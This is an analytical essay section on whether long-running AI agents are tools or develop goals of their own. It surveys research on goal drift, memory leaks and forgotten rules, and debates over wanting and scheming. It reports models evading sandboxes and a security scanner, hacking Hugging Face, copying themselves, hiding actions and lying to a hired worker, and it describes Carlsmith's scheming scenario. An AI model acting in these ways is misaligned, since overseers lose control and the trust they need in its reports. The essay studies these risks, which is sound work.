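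Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers once gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. That figure reflected uncertain measurements, and further observation settled the matter. An estimate of the risk of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects uncertainty about events that haven't happened yet. Research might also show that the risk of misalignment isn't zero, so the comparison is a good argument for more research but doesn't give any reassurance about the result. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to their essay, objects to using the "speculative" label to justify giving the risk low priority. It also disputes their claims that control is enough without alignment and that advanced AI would spread slowly.

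### What they wrote after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by its own models. Narayanan and Kapoor responded on 14 September in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They had expected caution to take effect when organisations adopted a system, but nobody had adopted these agents for the work they were doing, because the developers were still evaluating them.

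They concede that their original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be, and so how quickly it could improve in a field such as hacking.

They haven't changed their main position. They write that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and that further spending on control would achieve more than further spending on alignment. They don't consider control a solved problem, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also think the incidents support their expectation of continuity, because the misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm.

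This is a reasonable defence of the claim that people can control such systems. It gives less support to the prediction that they will, since a leading developer had the methods and didn't use them.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, also resists talk of "rogue AI". He told the news agency Anadolu in August that the agents had successfully pursued the goals they were given, in ways their operators didn't intend, and he suspects companies of exaggerating their systems' abilities. The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks similar behaviour has now appeared in too many places to be just publicity. But he compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in the wrong way, and in that comparison, too, the goal comes from a person. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), whose authors claim no expertise in AI, finds little evidence that agents act of their own volition,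 but still treats them as powerful tools that can do terrible damage.

Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, disagrees with the whole approach, saying in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (2026) that some agents are probably better understood as entities than as tools. His practical objection is stronger than the comparison with a species. To shut down a rogue agent, people would have to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it runs on, and have a way to force that hardware off. A company can do all this in its own data centre, but might be unable to do any of it if the agent is running on a stranger's machine in another country.

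### Drives that came from evolution

According to the argument from biology, people get hungry, fear heights and care about their reputation because ancestors with those drives left more descendants. Training a language model instead favours outputs that score well, and no earlier version of the model had to find food or escape a predator. On this view, people who expect AI to crave survival or power are projecting their own evolved drives onto it.

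Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) presents a deeper version of the argument, from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. He focuses more on what a creature must do to stay alive now than on its ancestry. A cell must be open to its surroundings to take in nutrients, but it must also stay separate from them or it will fall apart. Its membrane manages this conflict from moment to moment. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell itself, whatever anyone else wants from it.

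A language model has nothing comparable at stake. If a travel assistant books the wrong flight, its weights don't change. Di Paolo thinks an AI could care about its survival only if it were organised like a body, with parts that depended on one another and on the outside world, and that could fail. He imagines a robot that loses skills it doesn't use but risks overheating when it uses them, so it might suggest leaving a job until tomorrow.

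Running for longer wouldn't give today's agents this organisation, though some arrangements would bring them a little closer. For example, an agent that had to earn the money for its own computing, like the one in the earlier calculation, would stop running if it did its work badly. But its work still wouldn't build or repair its underlying model, so it would fall well short of Di Paolo's standard.

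The essay also corrects a story that Yudkowsky and Soares use about GPT-4 hiring a human worker. Transcripts show that researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person and gave it an account on the hiring site, a false name and a credit card. They also prompted it when it lost track of the job. GPT-4 did come up with the lie about poor eyesight itself.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blames language for how people interpret such stories. Nobody worries that Sora, a program that generates videos, will resist being switched off before it finishes a clip. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, similarly points out that one could describe a virus in the same dramatic terms as a group of AI agents, although nothing the agents did required loyalty or a fear of death. But the comparison offers little reassurance, because a virus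 can kill its host without fearing death.

The main reply to the biological argument is that training, like evolution, can produce wants in the behavioural sense, even without any urge to survive. Clark's boat-racing program had no body and no ancestors, and it still pursued points. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same program to show what can happen when developers train a system to maximise one measure over a long period. They expect agents built that way to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, but they don't deny that training can make a system pursue something.

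Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told Quanta that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The essay replies that for Di Paolo survival has to be the core goal and can't be a subgoal. This misses Hinton's point, because Di Paolo is describing what it takes to care about survival. Hinton's argument requires only a system that acts to stay in operation, much as a chess program protects its queen without caring about it.

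Mitchell's better answer is that intelligent agents don't behave like this. A person sent for a cup of coffee doesn't gather resources and make sure nobody can stop the errand. But even she accepts that a system that is only role-playing could have catastrophic effects if people gave it access to their bank accounts.

### A survey of 111 experts

Many people who work on AI accept some version of the tool view. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 graduate students, researchers and engineers. Field emailed 1,090 people, and roughly one in ten replied. Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers who took part came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

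Respondents rated nine statements. Those who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" were also more likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the "controllable tool" perspective. People with the "uncontrollable agent" perspective believe that advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Overall, 37% of respondents agreed with the statement about tools and 51% with the one about self-preservation and control.

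In the same survey, 43% of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The most emphasized finding concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as staying in operation. According to Field's abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of it. The detailed results are less striking, with 21% saying they knew at least a fair amount about the idea and 63% saying they had either never heard of it or had only heard of it.

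Of the respondents who knew the concept, 29% expected AIs without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, but people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it. Field had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. One passage is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the unfamiliarity explanation.

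Even with a random sample of 111 people, the 37% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. This sample wasn't random and included at most about ten safety researchers, and only 87 people reached the final third of the questionnaire. The survey is decent evidence that both outlooks exist among experts and that people who hold one belief in an outlook tend to hold the others. It can't establish how common either outlook is in the field, and it provides no evidence about which is correct.

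### What would count against the tool view

Narayanan and Kapoor made some testable predictions. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They exclude low-stakes persuasion, such as getting someone to give a £20 bonus to charity. Rapid adoption in high-stakes work would also be evidence against their view, and they call the adoption rate a key metric. In September they added that the usefulness of their framework depends partly on whether the reaction to the incidents changes how companies behave.

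Their continuity claim would be weaker if agents caused serious harm without smaller public failures first, or became good at concealing what they did. According to Anadolu, the UK's AI Security Institute has already reported a model that tried to hide what it had done, though the attempt was evidently detected.

These observations all concern control, and a system could defeat every control while pursuing exactly the goal its user typed in. Evidence that AI has wants of its own would be a system that protected itself when no instruction or assigned goal called for it. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which a chatbot copied itself to another server, but researchers had told it to achieve its goal "at all cost", so the experiment doesn't meet that standard.

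If an AI kept pursuing a goal after the user deleted it, that would be even stronger evidence against the tool view. But a travel assistant that still favoured cheap fares after the user deleted its instruction about price might have only a leftover bias, and a tool can have one, as when a car pulls to the left. The tool view would be hard to defend if the user blocked the cheap airlines and the assistant found another way to save money.

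## The case that running time and access are the danger, whatever the system wants

Suppose the tool view is right and a travel assistant never has an aim beyond the one its user typed in. It could still book the wrong week, email a passport scan to the wrong address or cancel a flight somebody needed. According to the third position, such mistakes are enough to make an always-active agent dangerous. It will make more of them the longer it runs, and each one can do more harm when the agent has access to more accounts.

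*We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lawyer who asks an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant fails to register that only the in-house team should see the brief, causing a privacy breach. A chatbot that made the same mistake could only have drafted a badly addressed email, which the lawyer might have caught before sending.

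### One harmful action in 10,000

The longer an agent runs, the more actions it can take, and the more likely it is that at least one will be harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, independent of the others. The chance that n actions are all harmless is then 0.9999ⁿ, so the chance of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 1% for 100 actions, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000.

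An assistant that acts only when its user asks about a trip might take ten actions a month, while one that acts every ten seconds takes 10,000 in a little over a day. Both could use the same model with the same error rate, but the second would be expected to make far more errors in the same period.

Real actions aren't independent, however, because one misunderstanding can affect many of them. Suppose 99 of every 100 assistants have a correct address book and never message the wrong person, while the hundredth has a faulty one and sends one message in 100 to the wrong person. The average is still one harmful action in 10,000. But after 10,000 actions each, only about 1% of the assistants have done any harm, and each of those has done harm about 100 times. A user who notices the first mistake can fix the address book and prevent the rest.

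The 63% could also be too low. The error rate might rise during a long run because the agent's notes fill up with old material, an early instruction loses its effect, or the agent drifts from its assigned goal. If the rate doubled halfway through the 10,000 actions, the chance of harm would be about 78%. The formula also leaves out sequences of actions that are each harmless but do damage together.

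Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a version of the result that doesn't require independence. It assumes that, at every opportunity to break a safety rule, an agent with a clean record has at least a fixed probability ε > 0 of breaking it, whatever has happened before. Each opportunity then multiplies the chance of still having a clean record by at most 1 − ε, so the chance of at least one violation after n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows.

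Without a floor on the risk, a violation may never happen. If the risk began at one in 10,000 and halved with each opportunity, the total chance of a violation would stay below two in 10,000 however long the agent ran. The 99 assistants with correct address books have no floor either. So "anything that can go wrong will eventually go wrong" isn't true of every agent. It depends on whether the agent's risk stays above some minimum.

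In this result, n is the number of opportunities to break a safety rule, not the number of hours or messages. An assistant that only reads fares all night runs for hours but gets few such opportunities. If its user connects a payment card, every fare it finds becomes an opportunity. Running time matters much more when the agent has access to something it can damage.

### A model that kept trying

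OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company used such an agent itself. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work on its own for very long periods and allowed limited internal use under monitoring.

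When earlier models ran into the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what they can reach, they stopped and returned to the user. The new model often looked for a way around them. In one evaluation, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but the contest's rules asked entrants to post them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's rules, spending about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox before it posted. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other entrants had already seen the new method, and a series of record-breaking entries used it.

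In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised its actions to get past the scanner, and said so openly in its comments to the user.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught these failures. The company says that evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods can miss them, and that many safety controls check one action at a time. Each action may look acceptable even when the whole sequence produces a result the user would not have approved.

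OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It then added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. It also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done. OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, so it restored limited internal access. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

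The post gives no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement was. "Low severity" also partly reflects luck. One missed action, a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on the machine, did no damage only because it timed out. The reassurance applies only to this deployment, and OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month.

OpenAI describes these as unwanted actions in pursuit of the user's goal, so the model need not have had a goal of its own. But running time doesn't fully explain them, because earlier models gave up at the same kind of obstacle. The new model wanted the outcome more strongly, in the behavioural sense, and a long run gave it time to keep trying. "Whatever the system wants" is therefore slightly too broad, because how hard an agent pursues a goal matters even if it may not matter whose goal it is.

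### What accumulates in memory

Long-running agents can also become less safe because of what they remember. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) imagine an office assistant at a medical practice that has stored notes about one patient's diabetes treatment and her family's heart problems. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication. Without any attack on the system or a malfunction in any single step, the assistant finds the first patient's notes and uses them in its reply.

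It is hard to measure how much memory contributes to such failures, because an agent's work also changes over time. The researchers showed this by running an assistant through 1,867 emails, in order, from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. The assistant's violations piled up, but so did those of an assistant with no memory. The emails had become more numerous and more sensitive as the company approached collapse.

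They therefore kept the questions the same and varied only the memory. They let an assistant work through a certain number of messages, froze its memory, and gave it 40 test requests without letting it store anything from the test. They repeated this with 200 more messages in the memory each time. The assistant also answered every request with no memory. They counted a failure as caused by memory only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without it was safe, and the unsafe content could have come from the stored material.

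The team tested eight memory designs on the Enron mailboxes and on two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university registrar's office, with about 4,000 interactions each. In the invented workplaces, designs that searched widely through old material eventually failed on about 30% to 50% of the test requests. The failure rate of a design that favoured recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%, however much history had built up. Failure rates were lower on the Enron mail but followed the same pattern. They still rose when the team shuffled the messages, which suggests that the amount of stored material matters more than its order.

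The researchers chose test requests that had already caused at least one memory design to fail in a pilot run, so these percentages don't estimate how often an office assistant would fail in practice. On randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose. A language model did the judging, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time.

The second experiment is closer to the always-active agents now on sale. It used OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each agent's memory held a note the agent had written about a routine job, and following the note uncritically would expose a password or other credential. The researchers then padded the memory with up to 20,000 tokens (perhaps 15,000 words) of unrelated, harmless developer conversations. In all seven combinations of model and platform tested, the agents exposed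 credentials more often as the padding grew, and no agent ever flagged the problem. GPT-5.4's rate of exposure levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw.

With only 20 test jobs, 10% is two jobs, so the exact figures mean little. The consistent direction of the results is more informative, and so is the small amount of padding, which an agent in daily use could collect within weeks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that when an agent has lasting memory, security analysts must examine its changing state as well as its individual inputs. That is difficult for users of a product like Dots, which at launch didn't let them view individual memories.

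### Rules from earlier in the conversation

An agent can also fail because it stops acting on something it was told. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox and to get approval before deleting any email, and the agent does so. After a long, unrelated conversation, the user asks it to carry on tidying, and it starts deleting emails without asking, even though the rule is still in the text the model receives.

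The researchers built 103 scenarios of this kind, involving things like email, files, calendars and payments, and ran each in four versions. The conversation between the rule and the resumed task was either short or long (about 6,000 tokens), and the user either did or didn't repeat the rule when resuming the task. The researchers counted a failure as a "GHOST" event, their name for this problem, if the agent did the long version safely when the user repeated the rule but completed it unsafely when the user didn't.

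GPT-5.5 failed in this way in 11.5% of cases (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%), and the other six models ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. The four versions help to explain why. GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1% of short conversations, whether or not the user repeated the rule, and in 1% of long conversations in which the user repeated it. The rate rose to 12.4% only when the conversation was long and the rule appeared only near its start. So the model could follow the rule, and a long conversation alone had little effect on whether it did.

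It would be a mistake to put 11.5% into the exposure formula, which would give a 91% chance of a violation within 20 resumed tasks. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose this weakness, some scenarios are much harder than others, and a user who lost some emails would presumably repeat the rule next time. The result is still a concern for agents that run for months, because a busy agent could produce a 6,000-token conversation in a morning, and users often give the most important instructions, such as "never spend more than £500 without asking", only once, at the beginning.

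### How much control people give up

These experiments measure particular failures. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, make a more general argument, that the more control people cede to an agent, the more risks it creates for them. (The first author is Margaret Mitchell, then at Hugging Face, and not the Melanie Mitchell who doubts that intelligent agents seek to survive.)

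They rank systems by what the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels, it chooses which branch of a program runs, then which tools to use and with what inputs, and then whether to continue with another step. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance. Developers who choose an agent's tools can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders, but they can't do this as reliably if it can write its own tools.

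They then examine how rising levels of autonomy affect values such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. Some effects are mixed, since an accurate agent with more freedom can save its user more time. But risks to privacy, security and safety rise with each level, partly because operations that seem safe separately can combine in harmful ways. The paper's conclusion describes a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the error was discovered only because people compared different warning systems.

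Mitchell and colleagues recommend semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. They base their case on a review of research and marketing material, which doesn't show how fast risk rises from one level of autonomy to the next. The false alarm is good evidence for keeping human checks, though the computers involved could only raise an alarm. The ranking of agents by autonomy also leaves out running time, so an agent that writes its own code for a minute ranks above one that has checked fares every day for a year. A fully autonomous agent that runs for a year would combine the risks of autonomy and long running time.

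*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) identifies four characteristics that increase a system's agency, each a matter of degree: reaching a goal without being told how, affecting the world without a person in between, acting as though designed to achieve a particular measurable objective, and making decisions that build on one another over a long period. A search engine that lists flights has little of any of these, while an assistant told to "keep my travel costs down" that books trips for a year has a good deal of all four.

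The paper gives a factory robot as an example of a system that runs for a long time but has little agency. The robot may work for years without an operator, but it affects only the product in front of it. This counts against the idea that running time is dangerous in itself.

Chan and colleagues are especially concerned about delayed harms from many small decisions. They cite reporting that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, although no single recommendation would have looked disastrous. They also describe systems that recommend posts or videos, which developers train to keep people engaged over long periods. Such a system has an incentive to change what its users like, because people with more predictable tastes may be easier to keep watching. It can have this incentive even if nobody gave it the objective of changing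 tastes and it has no wish to influence anyone.

### Agents that outlast their purpose

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, worries more about agents that nobody is using any more. He raised this concern in The Atlantic in 2024 and developed it in *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Lawfare, 2024), an interview with Kevin Frazier. He defines agents as systems that work out for themselves how to reach a general goal, act outside the chat window, and keep running after someone sets them up. The person who started one "might be long gone", and it would still behave the same way.

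In his example of how this can go wrong, which involves no AI, two Amazon booksellers each apparently had a program that reset the price of the same used book every day. One program set its price 1% below the other seller's. The other set its price about 30% above the first seller's, probably because its seller didn't own a copy and planned to buy one if an order came in. Each rule made sense on its own, but together they raised the price by almost 29% a day, which would take a $20 book past $2 million in about a month and a half. The price had reached about $2.4 million when a biologist, Michael Eisen, noticed it. Neither program had a high price as its goal, and no single price change was much of a mistake.

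This case was harmless, because nobody bought the book. Zittrain gives a worse example, in which somebody pays an agent $500 to make an enemy's life miserable wherever the enemy appears online, and then forgets the grudge. A person could pay for ten years of computing in advance, and anyone who wanted to stop the agent might struggle to find out where it was running. He compares such agents to space junk, because nobody is responsible for them or keeps an inventory of them.

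Zittrain suggests that agents should stop after a certain number of steps until a person restarts them. He takes the idea from the internet, where each packet of data carries a limit on how many times machines may pass it on. The machine that receives a packet at its limit discards it, which stops lost packets from circulating for ever. He also wants agents to carry something like a licence plate, so that people can trace them without publicly identifying their owners. His centre at Harvard continued this work in March with a workshop on infrastructure for agents (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

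*Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study, provides some evidence that agents can keep each other busy for no good reason. Two of the researchers' agents seemed to be stuck replying to each other, and their owner panicked and took one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then deliberately set up a loop of agents replying to each other. The agents used up resources and eventually took on new goals, such as establishing a protocol for working together. The experiment shows that this can happen, but because the loop was deliberate, it is little evidence of how often it would happen by accident.

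The commercial agents of late 2026 only partly fit Zittrain's description. He notes that a service people must keep paying for has a natural checkpoint and a payment record that can be traced to someone. The makers of Dots, Muse and Spark can also switch them off. OpenClaw, which runs on its owner's machine, fits his description better. The most extreme case, an agent that keeps running on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no one person controls) after its owner dies, is still fictional. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction written as a technical standard from 2035, sets out wills and probate for such agents.

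An abandoned agent does have a persistent goal. Because that goal came from outside the agent, anyone who found the agent could change the goal, but there may be nobody looking.

### Are these ordinary reliability problems?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that it shows anything new. Banks, airlines and power stations have long run software around the clock. Their engineers know that rare faults become likely over enough operations, so they use limits, logs, backups and human checks. On this view, an agent that forgets a rule or mixes up two patients' files is just unreliable, and its makers should fix it.

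Some fixes already work well in tests. Shen and colleagues built a defence that stores each safety rule separately, puts it back into the text the model reads when a related task comes up, and checks proposed actions against it before they take effect. With GPT-5.5, the defence eliminated GHOST events in their tests and raised the share of tasks completed safely from 76% to 94%. Al-Tawaha and colleagues trained a monitor that inspects what an agent has retrieved from memory before the agent answers. It caught at least 97% of the failures, but judging by its scores, roughly half or more of its warnings were false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor could cite both as examples of the control methods they want companies to use.

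Chan and colleagues reply that agency is distinct from mistakes and bugs. A bug is a flaw in instructions that somebody wrote. An agent works out its own way to reach a goal, so it can do harm by succeeding at its task in a way nobody anticipated. It can also look for a way around a safeguard, which a worn cable in a power station can't do. OpenAI's long-running model illustrates this better than anything available in 2023. The earlier models were less reliable, in that they gave up more easily, but they stayed in the sandbox. The new one was better at finishing its work and got out.

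This reply covers the forgotten rules and misplaced patient notes, which are reliability problems that better engineering may solve. It doesn't cover the sandbox failures, because some of the improvements that make an agent more useful also make it more likely to defeat its safeguards.

Reliability is also harder to establish for an agent that never stops. GPT-5.5 had no GHOST events in 515 test runs with the defence in place. Even if the runs were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 170, at 95% confidence. An agent with that rate would have a 63% chance of at least one failure in 170 opportunities. Showing that the rate was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

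Testing on that scale can expose an agent that forgets its instructions, because it will forget them whether or not anyone is checking. The same tests would reveal much less about a patient agent, like the one that books the comfortable seat until its user stops checking.

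## Whether skill at long tasks brings goals that outlast the task

A patient agent needs a goal that outlasts its tasks. No company sets out to build an agent that hides such a goal, but some AI safety researchers expect these goals to appear because companies are training AI systems to finish longer and longer jobs. People who hold the tool view think a system can get much better at long jobs and still have no goals once a job is over.

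### Obstacles and wanting

Nate Soares argued for the first view in a 2023 essay, *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Language models were then bad at long projects, such as large and novel engineering work, and they also didn't seem to want much. Some people took the lack of wanting as good news and asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Soares answered that the models' weakness at long projects and their apparent lack of wants were "more-or-less the same fact".

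Soares argues that long tasks are hard because they involve obstacles that nobody can fully plan for. Suppose a travel assistant has to arrange a three-month trip through ten countries, and a consulate closes, a ferry stops running and a bank blocks the card. The assistant has to notice each problem, find a way around it and return to arranging the same trip. If every obstacle made it switch to a new target, it would rarely reach the original one. In the behavioural sense, wanting an outcome means bringing it about despite obstacles. Soares therefore thinks that a system which gets better at long tasks must also come to want things more, and he finds the link almost tautological.

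He also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the system must pursue some target, but not necessarily the one its developers trained it on or the one its user asked for. People evolved to want things such as good meals, warm nights and admiring friends because those wants led them to leave more descendants. Their use of birth control shows that they were never aiming at descendants as such. Soares expects an AI's targets to be a similar mix of things that correlated with success in training. A system that is good at getting around obstacles might then treat the people trying to correct it as another obstacle.

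The first claim has held up well. OpenAI's long-running model was better at long tasks than earlier models and also harder to stop. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had stopped trying. But it was pursuing its user's goal, so its behavior doesn't support the second claim, on which most of the danger depends.

The chess program that plays for checkmate also shows a limit to the first claim. It overcomes only obstacles that are chess moves, so it does nothing if its opponent tips over the board. An assistant could likewise find a way around every closed ferry route and do nothing when its user deletes the job.

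### Can a new prompt change what the system wants?

Paul Christiano replied that Soares's argument used two meanings of "want". If a system wants cheap fares only in the sense that it finds good ways to get them when somebody asks, its user can change what it wants by asking for something else. Arguments about AI risk depend on a second sense, in which people can't control or test what an AI wants. Christiano called moving from the first sense to the second "a sleight of hand". He suggested asking what the same system does when told to maximise something else. It might keep pursuing the original goal, or it might just use its skill at predicting the results of actions to pursue the new one.

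Soares's defenders pointed out that the world is too large and surprising for a system to produce a complete plan in answer to one question. But a harness doesn't need a complete plan, because it prompts the model for only one step at a time. Together, the harness and model return to their target after every obstacle, though the model itself may only be responding to the latest prompt.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, answered that language models do want things, given suitable training, a suitable prompt and a harness. He regards wanting as a spectrum, with agents already some way along it and future systems further along. He accepted that models then had no preferences that stayed coherent over time, unless a prompt or harness was designed to give them some. He also asked how Christiano's position differed from Soares's, since Christiano thought AI systems were likely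 to end up wanting reward, meaning high scores like those they receive in training.

Kokotajlo's answer settles whether an agent can want something, but not whether the want belongs to its prompt or its weights. If a goal comes from the prompt, a user can delete it. The dispute is over whether practice at long tasks moves the goal into the model's weights, where it would affect other jobs and survive a new instruction. Soares gives a reason to expect skilled systems to pursue some goal stubbornly, but his only argument that the goal would be their own is an analogy with evolution.

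Even if skill at long tasks does bring goals that outlast the task, the result might not be dangerous. A reviewer of the essay points out that an AI could want to finish a long project and also want to be honest and helpful, and that it could put honesty and helpfulness first whenever they conflicted with the project, as people often do.

### What a week of training can reward

Whether a target ends up in the weights depends partly on how training works. Companies train agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores. An episode is the stretch of activity that a score covers. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "beyond-episode goal" for a goal about what happens after the episode ends.

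Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026 that current training gives models little reason to develop goals that outlast the task. He said developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most, so the natural prediction is that models learn to pursue short-term reward. Something else would have to explain the ambitious, long-range goals that would make power worth seeking. Shah allowed that developers might still train a deceptive AI by accident.

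The length of the episode matters because training scores only what happens within it. Suppose one version of the travel assistant saves its user £100 during a week-long episode. Another saves £90, because it spends part of the week winning trust that would let it save £1,000 the following year. The first version scores higher, so training favours it. Training works against a lasting goal whenever that goal leads a model to give up some of its present score.

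The argument is weaker when the lasting goal doesn't hurt performance on the task. A third version might care about low spending for years to come, find nothing useful to do about next year, and save £100 like the first. Both would get the same score, so training wouldn't favor either. Goals don't obviously come with an end date, and "keep fares low" is arguably simpler for training to produce than "keep fares low until Sunday".

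Carlsmith also describes a more worrying route, in which a model that cared about the distant future and understood that it was in training might aim for high scores so that training wouldn't change its goal. It would then do as well as any other model, and training could strengthen the goal along with the good work. It is hard to say how likely this is, because the model would have to understand its situation quite well and somehow acquire the goal.

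The one-week limit may not last. Shah said it applied "for now", and companies that want agents to manage month-long projects have an obvious motive to train them on longer episodes. OpenAI wrote in July that its models might act on their own for days or even weeks, but it was describing models in use and didn't say how long their training episodes were.

An episode can also be longer than the developer realizes. Suppose the assistant writes a note on Monday and uses it on Friday, and Friday's score affects the training of the model that wrote the note. The episode then covers both days, even if the developer counts them as two sessions. Developers who train an agent to use its memory well could lengthen its episodes this way without meaning to.

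Shah's argument is a good reason to doubt that current training pushes models towards year-long goals. It is a weaker reason to think that models have no such goals, because they can develop goals that training doesn't push them towards.

### A persistent goal in a text file

An AI can have a persistent goal without being trained to have one if somebody writes the goal down, like the line about travel costs in the assistant's settings. Many coding agents read such lines from a file at the start of every session. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, describes five that keep no memory and treat each task as independent. Several of these still load standing instructions from the user.

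Other agents in the survey write some of these lines themselves. A subgoal from one job could therefore become a standing goal for the next, with no change to the agent's weights. If the travel assistant noted "always look for a cheaper hotel" after one trip, it would do so on every later trip. The user could delete the note if the product showed it to them and they thought to look.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends listing exactly what persists in an agent, because a saved conversation, a learned skill and a password that still works are different things. It treats lasting permissions as a separate kind of risk from lasting memory. For example, a leftover note about hotels does little harm if the agent can no longer use the user's payment card.

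Supplied goals can also persist after the circumstances that made them sensible have changed. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on service tasks spread over several sessions, during which the user's situation and aims changed. The agents failed mainly because they assumed, without checking, that what they knew from earlier sessions was still true. An assistant that keeps booking the cheapest seat after its user gets a pay rise might seem to have a goal of its own, when it has only failed to notice that the user's old goal no longer applies.

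### Do agents keep the goals they are given?

If working on long tasks made agents single-minded, they should be hard to distract. Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Technical Report* (2025) with a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and arranged the available shares so that it couldn't do both. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news reports and emails that favoured the goal it hadn't been given, though none directly told it to switch.

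The researchers measured goal drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If the agent put 80% of its available money into shares that suited its goal when there was no pressure, and 60% when there was, it scored 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

Researchers tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs in each condition. When the instructions only stated a goal of profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the goal was low emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and ordering it to spend the whole budget on it greatly reduced drift in every model. An agent that abandons its goal after some discouraging emails, but keeps it when the instructions are more emphatic, is following its instructions more or less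 carefully and shows little sign of caring about profit or low emissions for their own sake.

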